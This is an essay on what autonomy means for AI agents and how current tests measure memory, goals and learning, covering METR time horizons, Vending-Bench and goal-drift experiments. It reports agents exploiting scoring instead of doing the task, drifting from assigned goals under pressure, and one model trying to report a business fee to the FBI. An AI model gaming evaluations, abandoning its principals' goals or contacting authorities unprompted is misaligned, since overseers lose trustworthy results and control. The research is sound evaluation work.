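None of the eight abilities on the 2022 list clearly requires a change in M. A clerk could remember everything relevant, keep up with the news and hold to her goals for twenty years, and still tackle each kind of problem the way her first employer taught her. Conversely, the phrase doesn't require the agent to keep its old skills as it learns new ones, or to remember particular events. The agent could keep the figure of 0.25 and forget all eight bugs.

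### Experience and the designer's knowledge

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) made learning part of the meaning of autonomy. They wrote that a system is autonomous to the extent that "its behavior is determined by its own experience". In a footnote, they mentioned the other common meaning, roughly that no human is in immediate control, and described their own definition as stronger.

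They describe a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. If the manufacturer knew the date of the trip in advance, it could build in a mechanism that turned the clock back six hours at the right moment. The clock would then show the correct time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer.

Another example is an agent that records everything it perceives and looks up the right action in a table, which for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. The agent's actions depend on what it perceives, but Russell and Norvig say it has no autonomy because the designer built in every answer. By the same reasoning, a thermostat has no autonomy, although it responds to the temperature of the room. To count as autonomous, an agent must also learn from experience how to respond to what it perceives.

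A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes two insects that fail in different ways. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle doesn't notice and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes inside to check the burrow before bringing the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will do this dozens of times. She responds to the caterpillar's new position but never learns that her plan is failing.

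Russell and Norvig's test is easier to pass than the condition about meta-strategies. The coding agent passes it to some extent once it learns to fix the clock in its tests, before its rule for choosing strategies changes. Russell and Norvig also don't expect full autonomy from the start, since an agent with no built-in knowledge would have to act at random until it had learned something.

The test is harder to apply to a language model, whose abilities come mostly from text that other people wrote. I would count those abilities as built in, because the model acquired them before it began the work its developers intended it for. A model that writes excellent code with frozen weights and no memory then scores lower than a much worse program that discovers one useful trick for itself. This ranking makes more sense if the purpose is to predict how a system will cope when its designer's assumptions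 turn out to be false, but it is strange if autonomy is supposed to be an achievement.

### Continual learning

Researchers already had several names for learning that continues in a changing environment. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) treats "continual", "lifelong" and "non-stationary" reinforcement learning as names for the same field, and classifies its problems by the scope of the changes and by what drives them.

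*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as a problem in which the best agents never stop learning. Researchers usually treat learning as a search for a solution instead, so an agent that has mastered Go can stop learning.

To make "never stop" precise, they describe an agent as a function that takes the history of its actions and observations and gives a probability for each possible next action. They then choose a set of agents, called a basis, and define a learning rule σ that selects one member of the basis for each history. An agent is a continual learner relative to that basis if it can be described as switching between members of the basis and there is no point after which it behaves like a single member forever.

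Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. For the coding agent, we could choose a basis with two members, one that always reads first and one that always reproduces the bug first. As long as both kinds of bug keep turning up, the agent will keep switching between the two, so it counts as a continual learner even if its rule for choosing never changes again. But if the basis contains every fixed rule for choosing between the strategies, the agent counts only if it keeps revising its rule. The second basis fits the phrase because it includes fixed meta-strategies among the things an agent could settle on.

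Abel and colleagues recognise this dependence and prove that, under a mild condition, a problem that counts as continual learning relative to one basis does not count relative to at least one other. They argue that any definition of learning probably needs an arbitrary reference point of this kind, and that in practice engineers' resources and designs limit the choice of basis. For a neural network, the natural basis is all possible settings of its weights, with gradient descent as the learning rule.

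Abel and colleagues also ran a small experiment in an environment with ten hidden versions, each with a different best way to act. At every step, the environment had a 0.001 probability of switching versions. Two agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error. One agent kept that fraction at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero and so stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more reward on average, a result they call unsurprising.

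The phrase is less strict about time than their definition. It requires learning during operation, but an agent could satisfy it by learning a good rule in its first year and keeping that rule for as long as it works.

### Learning how to learn

The more successful agent in that experiment learned continually, but it adapted to the latest switch in the same way as to the first. In meta-learning, experience with earlier tasks improves how a system learns later ones.

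*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps towards agents that learn throughout a long life. One of its principles is temporal uniformity, which means there are no special training periods. If the agent learns at all, it learns at every time step. Language models with separate stages for training and use violate this principle.

The plan's first step uses a very simple learner. It predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results, along with a constant. After each example, it corrects every weight:

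new wᵢ = old wᵢ + αᵢ × (correct answer − prediction) × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the ith input, rescaled to a standard range, and αᵢ is a step size that determines how far the weight moves. If the prediction is 10 too low and xᵢ is 1, a step size of 0.1 adds 1 to the weight and a step size of 0.5 adds 5.

Usually a human expert sets one step size for all the weights. Sutton and colleagues want an algorithm to learn a separate step size for each, large for relevant inputs and small for irrelevant ones. Changing a step size affects how much the learner adjusts that weight after its next error, but not the current prediction. In the coding example, the agent might learn that the number of programs involved is relevant and the day of the week isn't. It would then adjust faster when it met a new kind of bug.

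This is a clear mathematical example of experience changing how a system revises itself, but it is far from choosing between strategies for fixing software. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast page from the investor Sequoia Capital.

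Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe agents that come closer to the reader's phrase. They argue that agents should have one stream of experience that lasts for years, instead of short episodes from which little or nothing carries over. In one of their examples, an agent helps someone learn a language and adjusts its teaching methods over months or years. This agent has a long-term goal and learns while it works. If it also learned which methods suit which kinds of lesson, it would be learning a meta-strategy.

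The goal in this example comes from the user, who could ask for help with Spanish. The system could then turn that request into a reward based on exam results. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton allow an agent to adapt either by changing its weights or within its context.

A system can learn from its own experience without learning online. Silver and Sutton's main example of the new era is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had created over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. To the extent that this happened before anyone used the program, it was training rather than online learning.

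### Learning in context, in memory and in the weights

A language model system can keep a lesson in its context window, its external memory or its weights. The choice affects how long the lesson lasts, where the system can use it and how it might be lost.

| | Context window | External memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the lesson lasts | Until the text leaves the window | Until something deletes or overwrites it | Until further training changes it |
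| Where it can help | The rest of the current session | Any later task for which the scaffold loads it, even with another model | Potentially any task, with nothing to load |
| What can go wrong | The scaffold removes something the agent still needs | The scaffold loads the wrong notes, or a rewrite destroys the right ones | New training damages old skills |
| How people can correct it | Delete the text | Edit or delete the note | Usually train the model again |

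*LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents whose context keeps growing, includes several ways to manage the first two. With context editing, the scaffold prunes the window by fixed rules. With memory tools, the model can create, read, update and delete files that last from one conversation to the next. An agent with only context editing would have to rediscover the problem with the company's database in every new conversation.

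Text has practical advantages over weights. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that people can read what the system has learned and that several models can share it. But a weaker model may make poorer use of notes that a stronger one wrote. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that its method reduces this performance loss by 4–7% compared with earlier methods.

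An agent doesn't have to retrieve lessons stored in its weights. But many skills depend on the same weights, so training on new material can ruin old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If the company fine-tuned its agent on bugs from the ticketing system, the agent might get worse at fixing the booking system. Networks can also lose some of their ability to learn anything new, which is called plasticity loss.

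One commenter on nostalgebraist's post suggested letting a language model keep training on its own dialogues, including the other person's messages. This might solve the problem of loading the right note, but it would also train the model on its own mistakes and on anything false that users told it, and nobody could remove those errors by deleting a file.

Sudden forgetting can happen with external memory too. Zhang and colleagues studied a method in which a model rewrites all its notes after each task. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

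### Experiments on agents that learn strategies

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) tested whether a language model agent can learn strategies from its own successes and failures. The agent starts with an empty memory, receives tasks one at a time and never sees the correct answers. Before each task, the scaffold searches the memory for experiences with similar tasks and adds the lessons from them to the agent's instructions. After the task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. The system then writes new lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice, and adds them to the memory.

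The main test was WebArena, a set of tasks on websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. Ouyang and colleagues compared their system with a memoryless agent and two earlier memory systems. One, Synapse, stores records of past attempts, and the other, AWM, stores routines taken from successful ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed.

| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
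|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank did best with all three models. It also reduced the average number of steps per task, from 9.7 to 8.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems, it raised that model's success rate from 34.2% to 38.8%.

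Learning from failure accounted for part of the gain. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it also learned from failures. AWM's score fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it also received failures, which suggests that records of failed attempts are of little use unless the system turns them into advice.

The system can also learn the wrong lesson when the judge mislabels an attempt as a success or a failure. On the shopping tasks, the judge was right only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found that the system's success rate was similar when the judge was 70% to 90% accurate, and highest at 100%. Average performance was therefore fairly robust to wrong labels. However, the system only adds lessons to its memory, so a bad one stays and could lead to mistakes on a later task that resembles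 the one it came from.

WebArena tasks that involve more than one website are a better test of whether lessons transfer. ReasoningBank raised the success rate on these tasks from 10.3% to 13.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 6.9% to 13.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0% to 3.4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These percentages are consistent with a set of 29 tasks. If so, each gain is only one or two more completed tasks, which is very weak evidence of transfer.

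Ouyang and colleagues describe how the advice on finding information about a particular user developed over time. At first, the advice was for the agent to look for the right links. Later versions were to double-check identifiers, to use search and filters, and finally to compare its findings with the task's requirements. The system was improving a strategy, in the sense used in the coding example.

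It is less clear that the system learned a meta-strategy. It always selected lessons from the most similar tasks, and this rule didn't change during the experiment. It didn't learn that some lessons help more than others, or that two tasks can look alike but need different methods. Ouyang and colleagues kept the selection rule simple to show the effect of the lessons themselves. A lesson could still influence which strategy the model chooses after reading it, but the experiment doesn't measure that effect separately.

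Zhang and colleagues' system, ACE, goes a little further. It keeps a "playbook" of short items and uses one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which items helped or misled it. The Reflector draws lessons from the attempt. The Curator turns the lessons into additions or corrections, which ordinary software merges into the playbook. Because the model never rewrites the whole playbook, it can't condense it to almost nothing in a single step.

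ACE can learn from a set of training tasks before use, or it can learn online, during use, by attempting each test task with its current playbook and then updating the playbook from the attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested it on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated applications such as email, and on specialised tasks such as labelling financial documents. They report average gains over strong baselines of 10.6% on the agent tasks and 8.6% on the financial ones. These averages combine both kinds of learning, so they don't show how much online learning contributes by itself.

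Each item in the playbook has counters for how often the Generator marked it as helpful or harmful. These counts are evidence of which advice works, and an agent that used them to choose between strategies would change part of M as we defined it. But the procedures for reflecting on attempts and curating lessons stay fixed, and we can't tell from the reported gains whether the agent made better choices or just had more advice.

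*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* tries to improve those procedures. It treats ACE's fixed sequence of generating, reflecting and curating as one of many possible skills for building a context, and searches for better ones. An agent then uses these skills to learn from attempts at tasks. The method trained 13.6 times faster than ACE and needed 4.8 times fewer attempts to reach a higher accuracy on the training tasks. Its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

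Of these three systems, this one comes closest to learning a meta-strategy, because experience changes how it revises its strategies. However, these results come from training and don't show that an agent can keep improving this skill while it works for a user. ReasoningBank learned online but had a fixed rule for selecting lessons, so neither experiment shows everything the phrase covers.

A more direct experiment would make two copies of an agent after a few hundred tasks and give them the same facts and strategies. One would keep the rule it had developed for choosing strategies, and the other would go back to the original rule. If the first did better on new kinds of task, that would be evidence of a learned meta-strategy.

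### The objection that updating is trivial

The reader who called autonomy "a trivial and obvious modification" likened giving a chatbot the date or the news to adding a toaster to a computer, borrowing from computer scientist Scott Aaronson's joke about "Toaster Enhanced Turing Machines". The toaster lets the computer make toast but doesn't make it a more powerful kind of computer.

Silver and Sutton say that a language model can write text into its own context and then read it, so in principle it can carry out any algorithm. If that is right, a system with frozen weights and enough storage needs no new kind of computing power to keep its knowledge up to date, which supports his view. The success of ReasoningBank and ACE, which add fairly simple software to an existing model, also supports it.

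But a system that can run any algorithm won't necessarily run the right one. An old home computer with unlimited storage could also run any algorithm in principle, but somebody would still have to write the program. The date is an especially easy case because the designer already knows that the chatbot will need it and where to put it, just as the manufacturer of Russell and Norvig's clock knew about the trip to Australia. The news is harder because nobody knows in advance which stories will matter or what they will affect.

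Suppose the coding agent reads on Monday that the company's payment provider will close on 1 June. If someone asks about the provider on Tuesday, the agent gives the right answer. The closure should also affect the agent's other work, even when nobody points out the connection. The agent should stop writing new code that relies on the provider and reconsider last year's decision not to add a second one. If a test fails on 2 June, it should suspect the closure before it looks for a bug. It should also warn the company about a page that promises refunds within two days, because only this provider pays that quickly.

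The refund page doesn't mention the provider, so a search for the provider's name won't find the page. A search for similar text, like the one in ReasoningBank, may not find it either. While doing another task, the agent has to work out that the promise depends on the provider.

Having the scaffold load the news for every task and leaving the model to work out the consequences may well be enough for one fact and a capable model. But after a year the agent will have read thousands of stories, and loading all of them would fill the context window with mostly irrelevant text. Something has to select the facts that matter for each task, and the agent could learn from its mistakes to select them better. What it learned would be a meta-strategy, so the objector is assuming an easy solution to one of the problems that the phrase describes.

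## What tests of autonomy measure in current systems

Most tests of autonomy give an agent one task at a time and record whether it succeeds. A test of whether an agent can keep a payment provider's closure in mind for a year would have to last a year or simulate one. Researchers have also measured how long agents work before a person steps in, whether they keep to an assigned goal under pressure, and how much their mistakes vary between attempts. Each of these measurements is evidence about only one or two components of autonomy.

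### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

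The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It puts the model in a scaffold with tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

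METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. We can write a logistic curve of this kind as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 120 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

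At its horizon, a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon |
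|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The last two values are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally because the suite has few very long tasks, and many of the estimates of how long people take to complete them are guesses. For Mythos Preview, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

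METR had tried to avoid this problem by raising the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Within weeks, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved so much of it that it could hardly distinguish between them.

On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One open-ended task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also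 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on work that software can check, but this is much harder when only an expert can judge the work.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

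The other reanalysis, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), casts doubt on the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. It used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and allowed the added difficulty to vary. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

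### Long tasks and long-term goals

METR says the horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon might never have worked for 12 hours.

METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work that people can't easily split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem, which only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand. An agent must remember its earlier work and keep pursuing the same goal to finish such a task, so a long time horizon is good evidence of memory and goal-keeping within a task.

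METR's horizon measure provides no evidence about what happens between tasks. The runs are independent, so an agent starts its sixth attempt at a task with nothing from the first five. Two agents that were equally good at single tasks would get the same horizon, even if one forgot everything afterwards and the other remembered and improved. The measure also doesn't test whether a goal would survive a change of task, because each run ends when the task does.

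The horizon doesn't measure independence either. METR has every model work without anyone to consult during a run, so this condition can't explain why one model scores higher than another. As with Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation, the score depends on how well an agent does alone and doesn't show how often it would choose to ask for help.

### Success on real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates the share of research tasks for the company's staff that its agents finished on their own. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If we read these figures as a time horizon, the task length at which agents succeeded half the time was still below about four hours in October. Several months earlier, METR had measured Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

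Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses this gap as its main evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do. Naam argues that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. METR partly agrees. In its own research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

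Part of the gap may come from how the two organisations count human time. METR's contractors are new to each project, and METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. A task that takes such a contractor 16 hours could take much less time for an employee who already knows the code. The models and kinds of task also differ. Naam is right that METR's number does not show how long a job one can safely hand over at work, but OpenAI's success rates still at least doubled in seven months.

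The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. An agent might therefore work unsupervised on one part of a researcher's job and need help with another.

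AI can speed up research without working autonomously. An 11-week METR investigation found that Anthropic had made roughly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". The investigation was not fully independent of Anthropic, because it relied partly on the company's own index of model ability and on employees' accounts of their own productivity.

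### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring independence. It uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from other companies' software that calls Anthropic's models. The main measure is turn duration, which is how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

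The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Turn duration grew smoothly, without jumping when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. If so, turn duration depends on the users as well as the system, as one would expect of a measure of independence. It is a rough measure, because a faster model would finish the same work in a shorter turn and look less autonomous.

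New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes both changes to users watching for trouble instead of checking every action in advance. On a scale like Feng and colleagues', the user moves from approver towards observer but can still step in.

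Claude also stopped itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer users a choice between approaches (35% of stops). An agent that stops to ask is less independent during that turn, but users may give it longer tasks because they expect it to ask.

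For software built by other companies, Anthropic could see only single actions, such as sending a message or running a program. It had Claude rate the autonomy and risk of nearly a million of these actions from 1 to 10. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and routine checks that a system was running averaged 8.0, while restaurant reservations fell between 3 and 4. Like the thermostat, the reminders score highly because nobody directs each action.

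Anthropic studied only its own models, and one of those models produced the ratings. Anthropic also could not see whether a person reviewed an action later, so its finding that 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved could be too low. The data end in early 2026.

### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can keep doing a simple job for a long time. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. Each step is easy, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, far more than the context window holds, so the agent has tools for saving notes. The score is the agent's net worth at the end.

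Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. Every model had runs that went wrong. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and some then spent the rest of the run on something irrelevant. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the business had closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

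Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these failures and when the context window filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause. An agent that treats its stock as delivered, finds the machine empty and never reconsiders the delivery date has failed to update its picture of the world. The ability to make such updates is on the 2022 list, and a larger store of notes would not supply it.

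These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each running one machine. *AutoVend* (2026) describes these and newer tests in which agents run online shops or a supermarket. It also points out that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded. An agent could make money because it remembered its orders, learned what customers buy, or guessed a good price on the first day and never changed it.

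### Goals under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from its original instructions over time. They put agents in a simulated stock market and gave each a goal in its system prompt. Some agents then faced pressure to pursue a competing goal. Others first had to work toward a different goal that served the main one, and then return to the main goal.

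Suppose an agent's goal is to own shares in companies with low emissions, but it must first raise money by trading for profit. Once it has enough, it should sell any shares it bought in polluting companies. It can drift from its goal by buying more of these shares or by keeping the ones it has. The drift score compares its behaviour with that of an agent that faced no pressure to trade for profit.

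All the agents drifted to some extent, but some drifted far more than others. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and when they faced adversarial pressure.

Arike and colleagues found evidence that pattern-matching was part of the cause. As the context grew, agents became more likely to continue whatever they had been doing. The goal was in the context throughout, but a long record of other behaviour outweighed it. In the temporal gap that Perrier and Bennett describe, by contrast, the scaffold fails to load a commitment.

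*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models. They mostly resisted the pressure, but many drifted when they had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A company that replaces its agent with a better one and gives it the old agent's history could therefore pass on the drift.

These experiments test goal persistence more directly than METR's horizon does, because the agent's immediate task changes while its main goal should not. They don't test whether the agent keeps a goal from one session to the next. The experimenters also set all the goals, so the results provide no evidence about any goals of the agent's own.

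### Bias, variance and incoherence

An agent can fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The study defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three agents each try twice:

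| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 and 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 and 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even after allowing for task difficulty. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several settings variance made up a larger share of the error in larger models. The study concludes that failures of capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

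Error-incoherence, the share of an agent's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the agent becomes more consistent. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.75. A high value therefore means that much of the remaining error comes from variance, which doesn't show that the agent's behaviour as a whole is erratic.

Variance between runs also differs from incoherence over time. The customer who pays to swap pizza slices in a circle might make the same swaps every evening. His behavior would then have zero variance, even though his preferences are incoherent. An agent might also settle on a different goal in each run and pursue it steadily to the end. Its results would vary a great deal between runs, but its behavior within each run would be coherent.

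Bias can come from a false belief rather than a goal, as when a model always gives the wrong date for a battle. The formula is useful for predicting whether a failure will repeat, but to learn whether an agent has a stable goal, researchers would have to change its circumstances and see whether it reaches the same result another way.

### Gaps in the available tests

Lassiter and Bent surveyed the available tests for AI agents and found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Following Feng and colleagues, they argue that these benchmarks are insufficient and that tests should measure how much user involvement an agent requests. Anthropic's count of clarifying questions is one such measure.

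They also recommend new benchmarks for memory and for awareness of the current state, and note that researchers who rank agents by tasks "mastered" have not defined mastery. Existing measures leave much untested. In one test of whether agents preserve context, "long range" means eight steps or more, whereas the 2022 list includes memories that last for years. A proposed measure of adaptability subtracts an agent's score without examples from its score with a few examples. This measures how much the examples help at the time, but not whether the agent remembers them afterwards.

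One measure of drift calculates how far an agent's internal state has moved from a fixed reference state. Learning something useful also moves that state, so distance alone can't distinguish learning from the loss of a goal. The survey describes using the speed of the change to separate them, but an agent might learn quickly or lose its goal slowly.

### Memory, goals, coherence and learning

The evidence for memory is strongest within a single task. Agents that complete work that would take a person many hours must keep track of what they have tried. To test memory across sessions, a tester could stop an agent halfway through a simulated year, restart it with only its saved notes, and compare it with a copy that ran without interruption.

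Newer models seem fairly good at keeping an assigned goal under direct pressure, but less good when the record they are given suggests a different goal. There is much less evidence about goals that no one assigned. Szeider's agents, which chose their own projects, ran for only ten cycles.

None of these tests checks for the preference reversals that would show temporal incoherence in the strict sense. The vending machine failures come closest to showing incoherent beliefs, because the agents acted on assumptions that their own observations contradicted.

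Learning is the component these tests measure least. METR's design excludes it, and the growth in Claude Code's longest turns may reflect what users learned. The strategy-learning experiments show agents improving from experience, though mostly by collecting better advice. A simulated business could test learning over a longer period if customers' tastes stayed the same all year. The tester would compare the agent's profit in the twelfth month with the profit of a copy that started that month with the same stock and cash but no notes.

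## Whether goals, memory and adaptation form one property

Most tests of AI agents measure memory, goals or learning separately. If these were one property, we could learn about the others from a good test of any one of them.

Components can form one property in a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, a system cannot have one component without the others, just as a triangle cannot have three equal sides without three equal angles. In the loose sense, a system could have one component alone, but whatever produces one usually produces the others, as running usually strengthens both the heart and the legs. Nostalgebraist called the eight abilities he listed a "cluster", which fits either sense.

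### Memory that serves goals

The 2022 list suggests an argument for the strict sense. In *autonomy*, nostalgebraist wanted a system to keep or forget things "in a way that serves its goals". This kind of memory requires goals, and the same seems to be true of memory in general. A system with more experience than it can use has to select from it by some standard, and the obvious one is usefulness for some goal.

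The argument's weak step is from a standard to a goal. Suppose a web browser keeps copies of pages so that they load faster, and when it runs out of space it deletes the copy that the user has left unopened for longest. On average the user is unlikely to need that page again, so deleting it is a sensible way to forget. But an engineer chose this standard, and the browser itself represents no goal. Its rule is the same whether the user is planning a holiday or writing a thesis.

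Goals improve memory by helping a system remember the right things. The browser's rule would delete a receipt that nobody has opened since June, whereas a system that has to file a tax return in April has a reason to keep it. This supports the loose sense, because goals help a system remember but aren't required for it.

A persistent goal also needs some memory, since the system must store the goal for it to guide later choices. But storing a goal takes much less memory than storing experiences. For example, a delivery robot can start every morning with the same goal and no record of the previous day.

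### An objective for every step of reasoning

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues for a much stronger form of unity, in which general intelligence is a single property that a system either has or lacks. Ruthenis compares it to Turing completeness, the ability to run any computable program, which a set of rules for handling data also either has or lacks.

Ruthenis describes general intelligence as the ability to navigate any environment, to find good rules of thumb for a new one without much trial and error, and to use any knowledge relevant to the current task. He also equates it with consequentialism and with autonomy, by which he means staying "on-track" across different environments and levels of abstraction. He cites nostalgebraist's post as another description of the same thing. On this view, memory, adaptation and goals look like three properties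 only because people describe one ability in different ways.

What connects them is that every use of general intelligence "has to take in some objective as an input". We can write this as a function:

a = f(s, k, g)

Here s is the situation, k is what the system knows, g is the objective and a is the action. Without g, the function has no output, just as a route planner can't give directions without a destination.

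Some thinking seems to have no objective, such as recognising a tune in a shop. Ruthenis could classify that as a reflex, since he says people are not generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating. His premise would then be fairly safe, though partly because of how he defines general intelligence.

The premise doesn't show that the objective stays the same. Compare two statements about the steps t of a system's reasoning:

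∀t ∃g: some goal g guides step t

∃g ∀t: one goal g guides every step t

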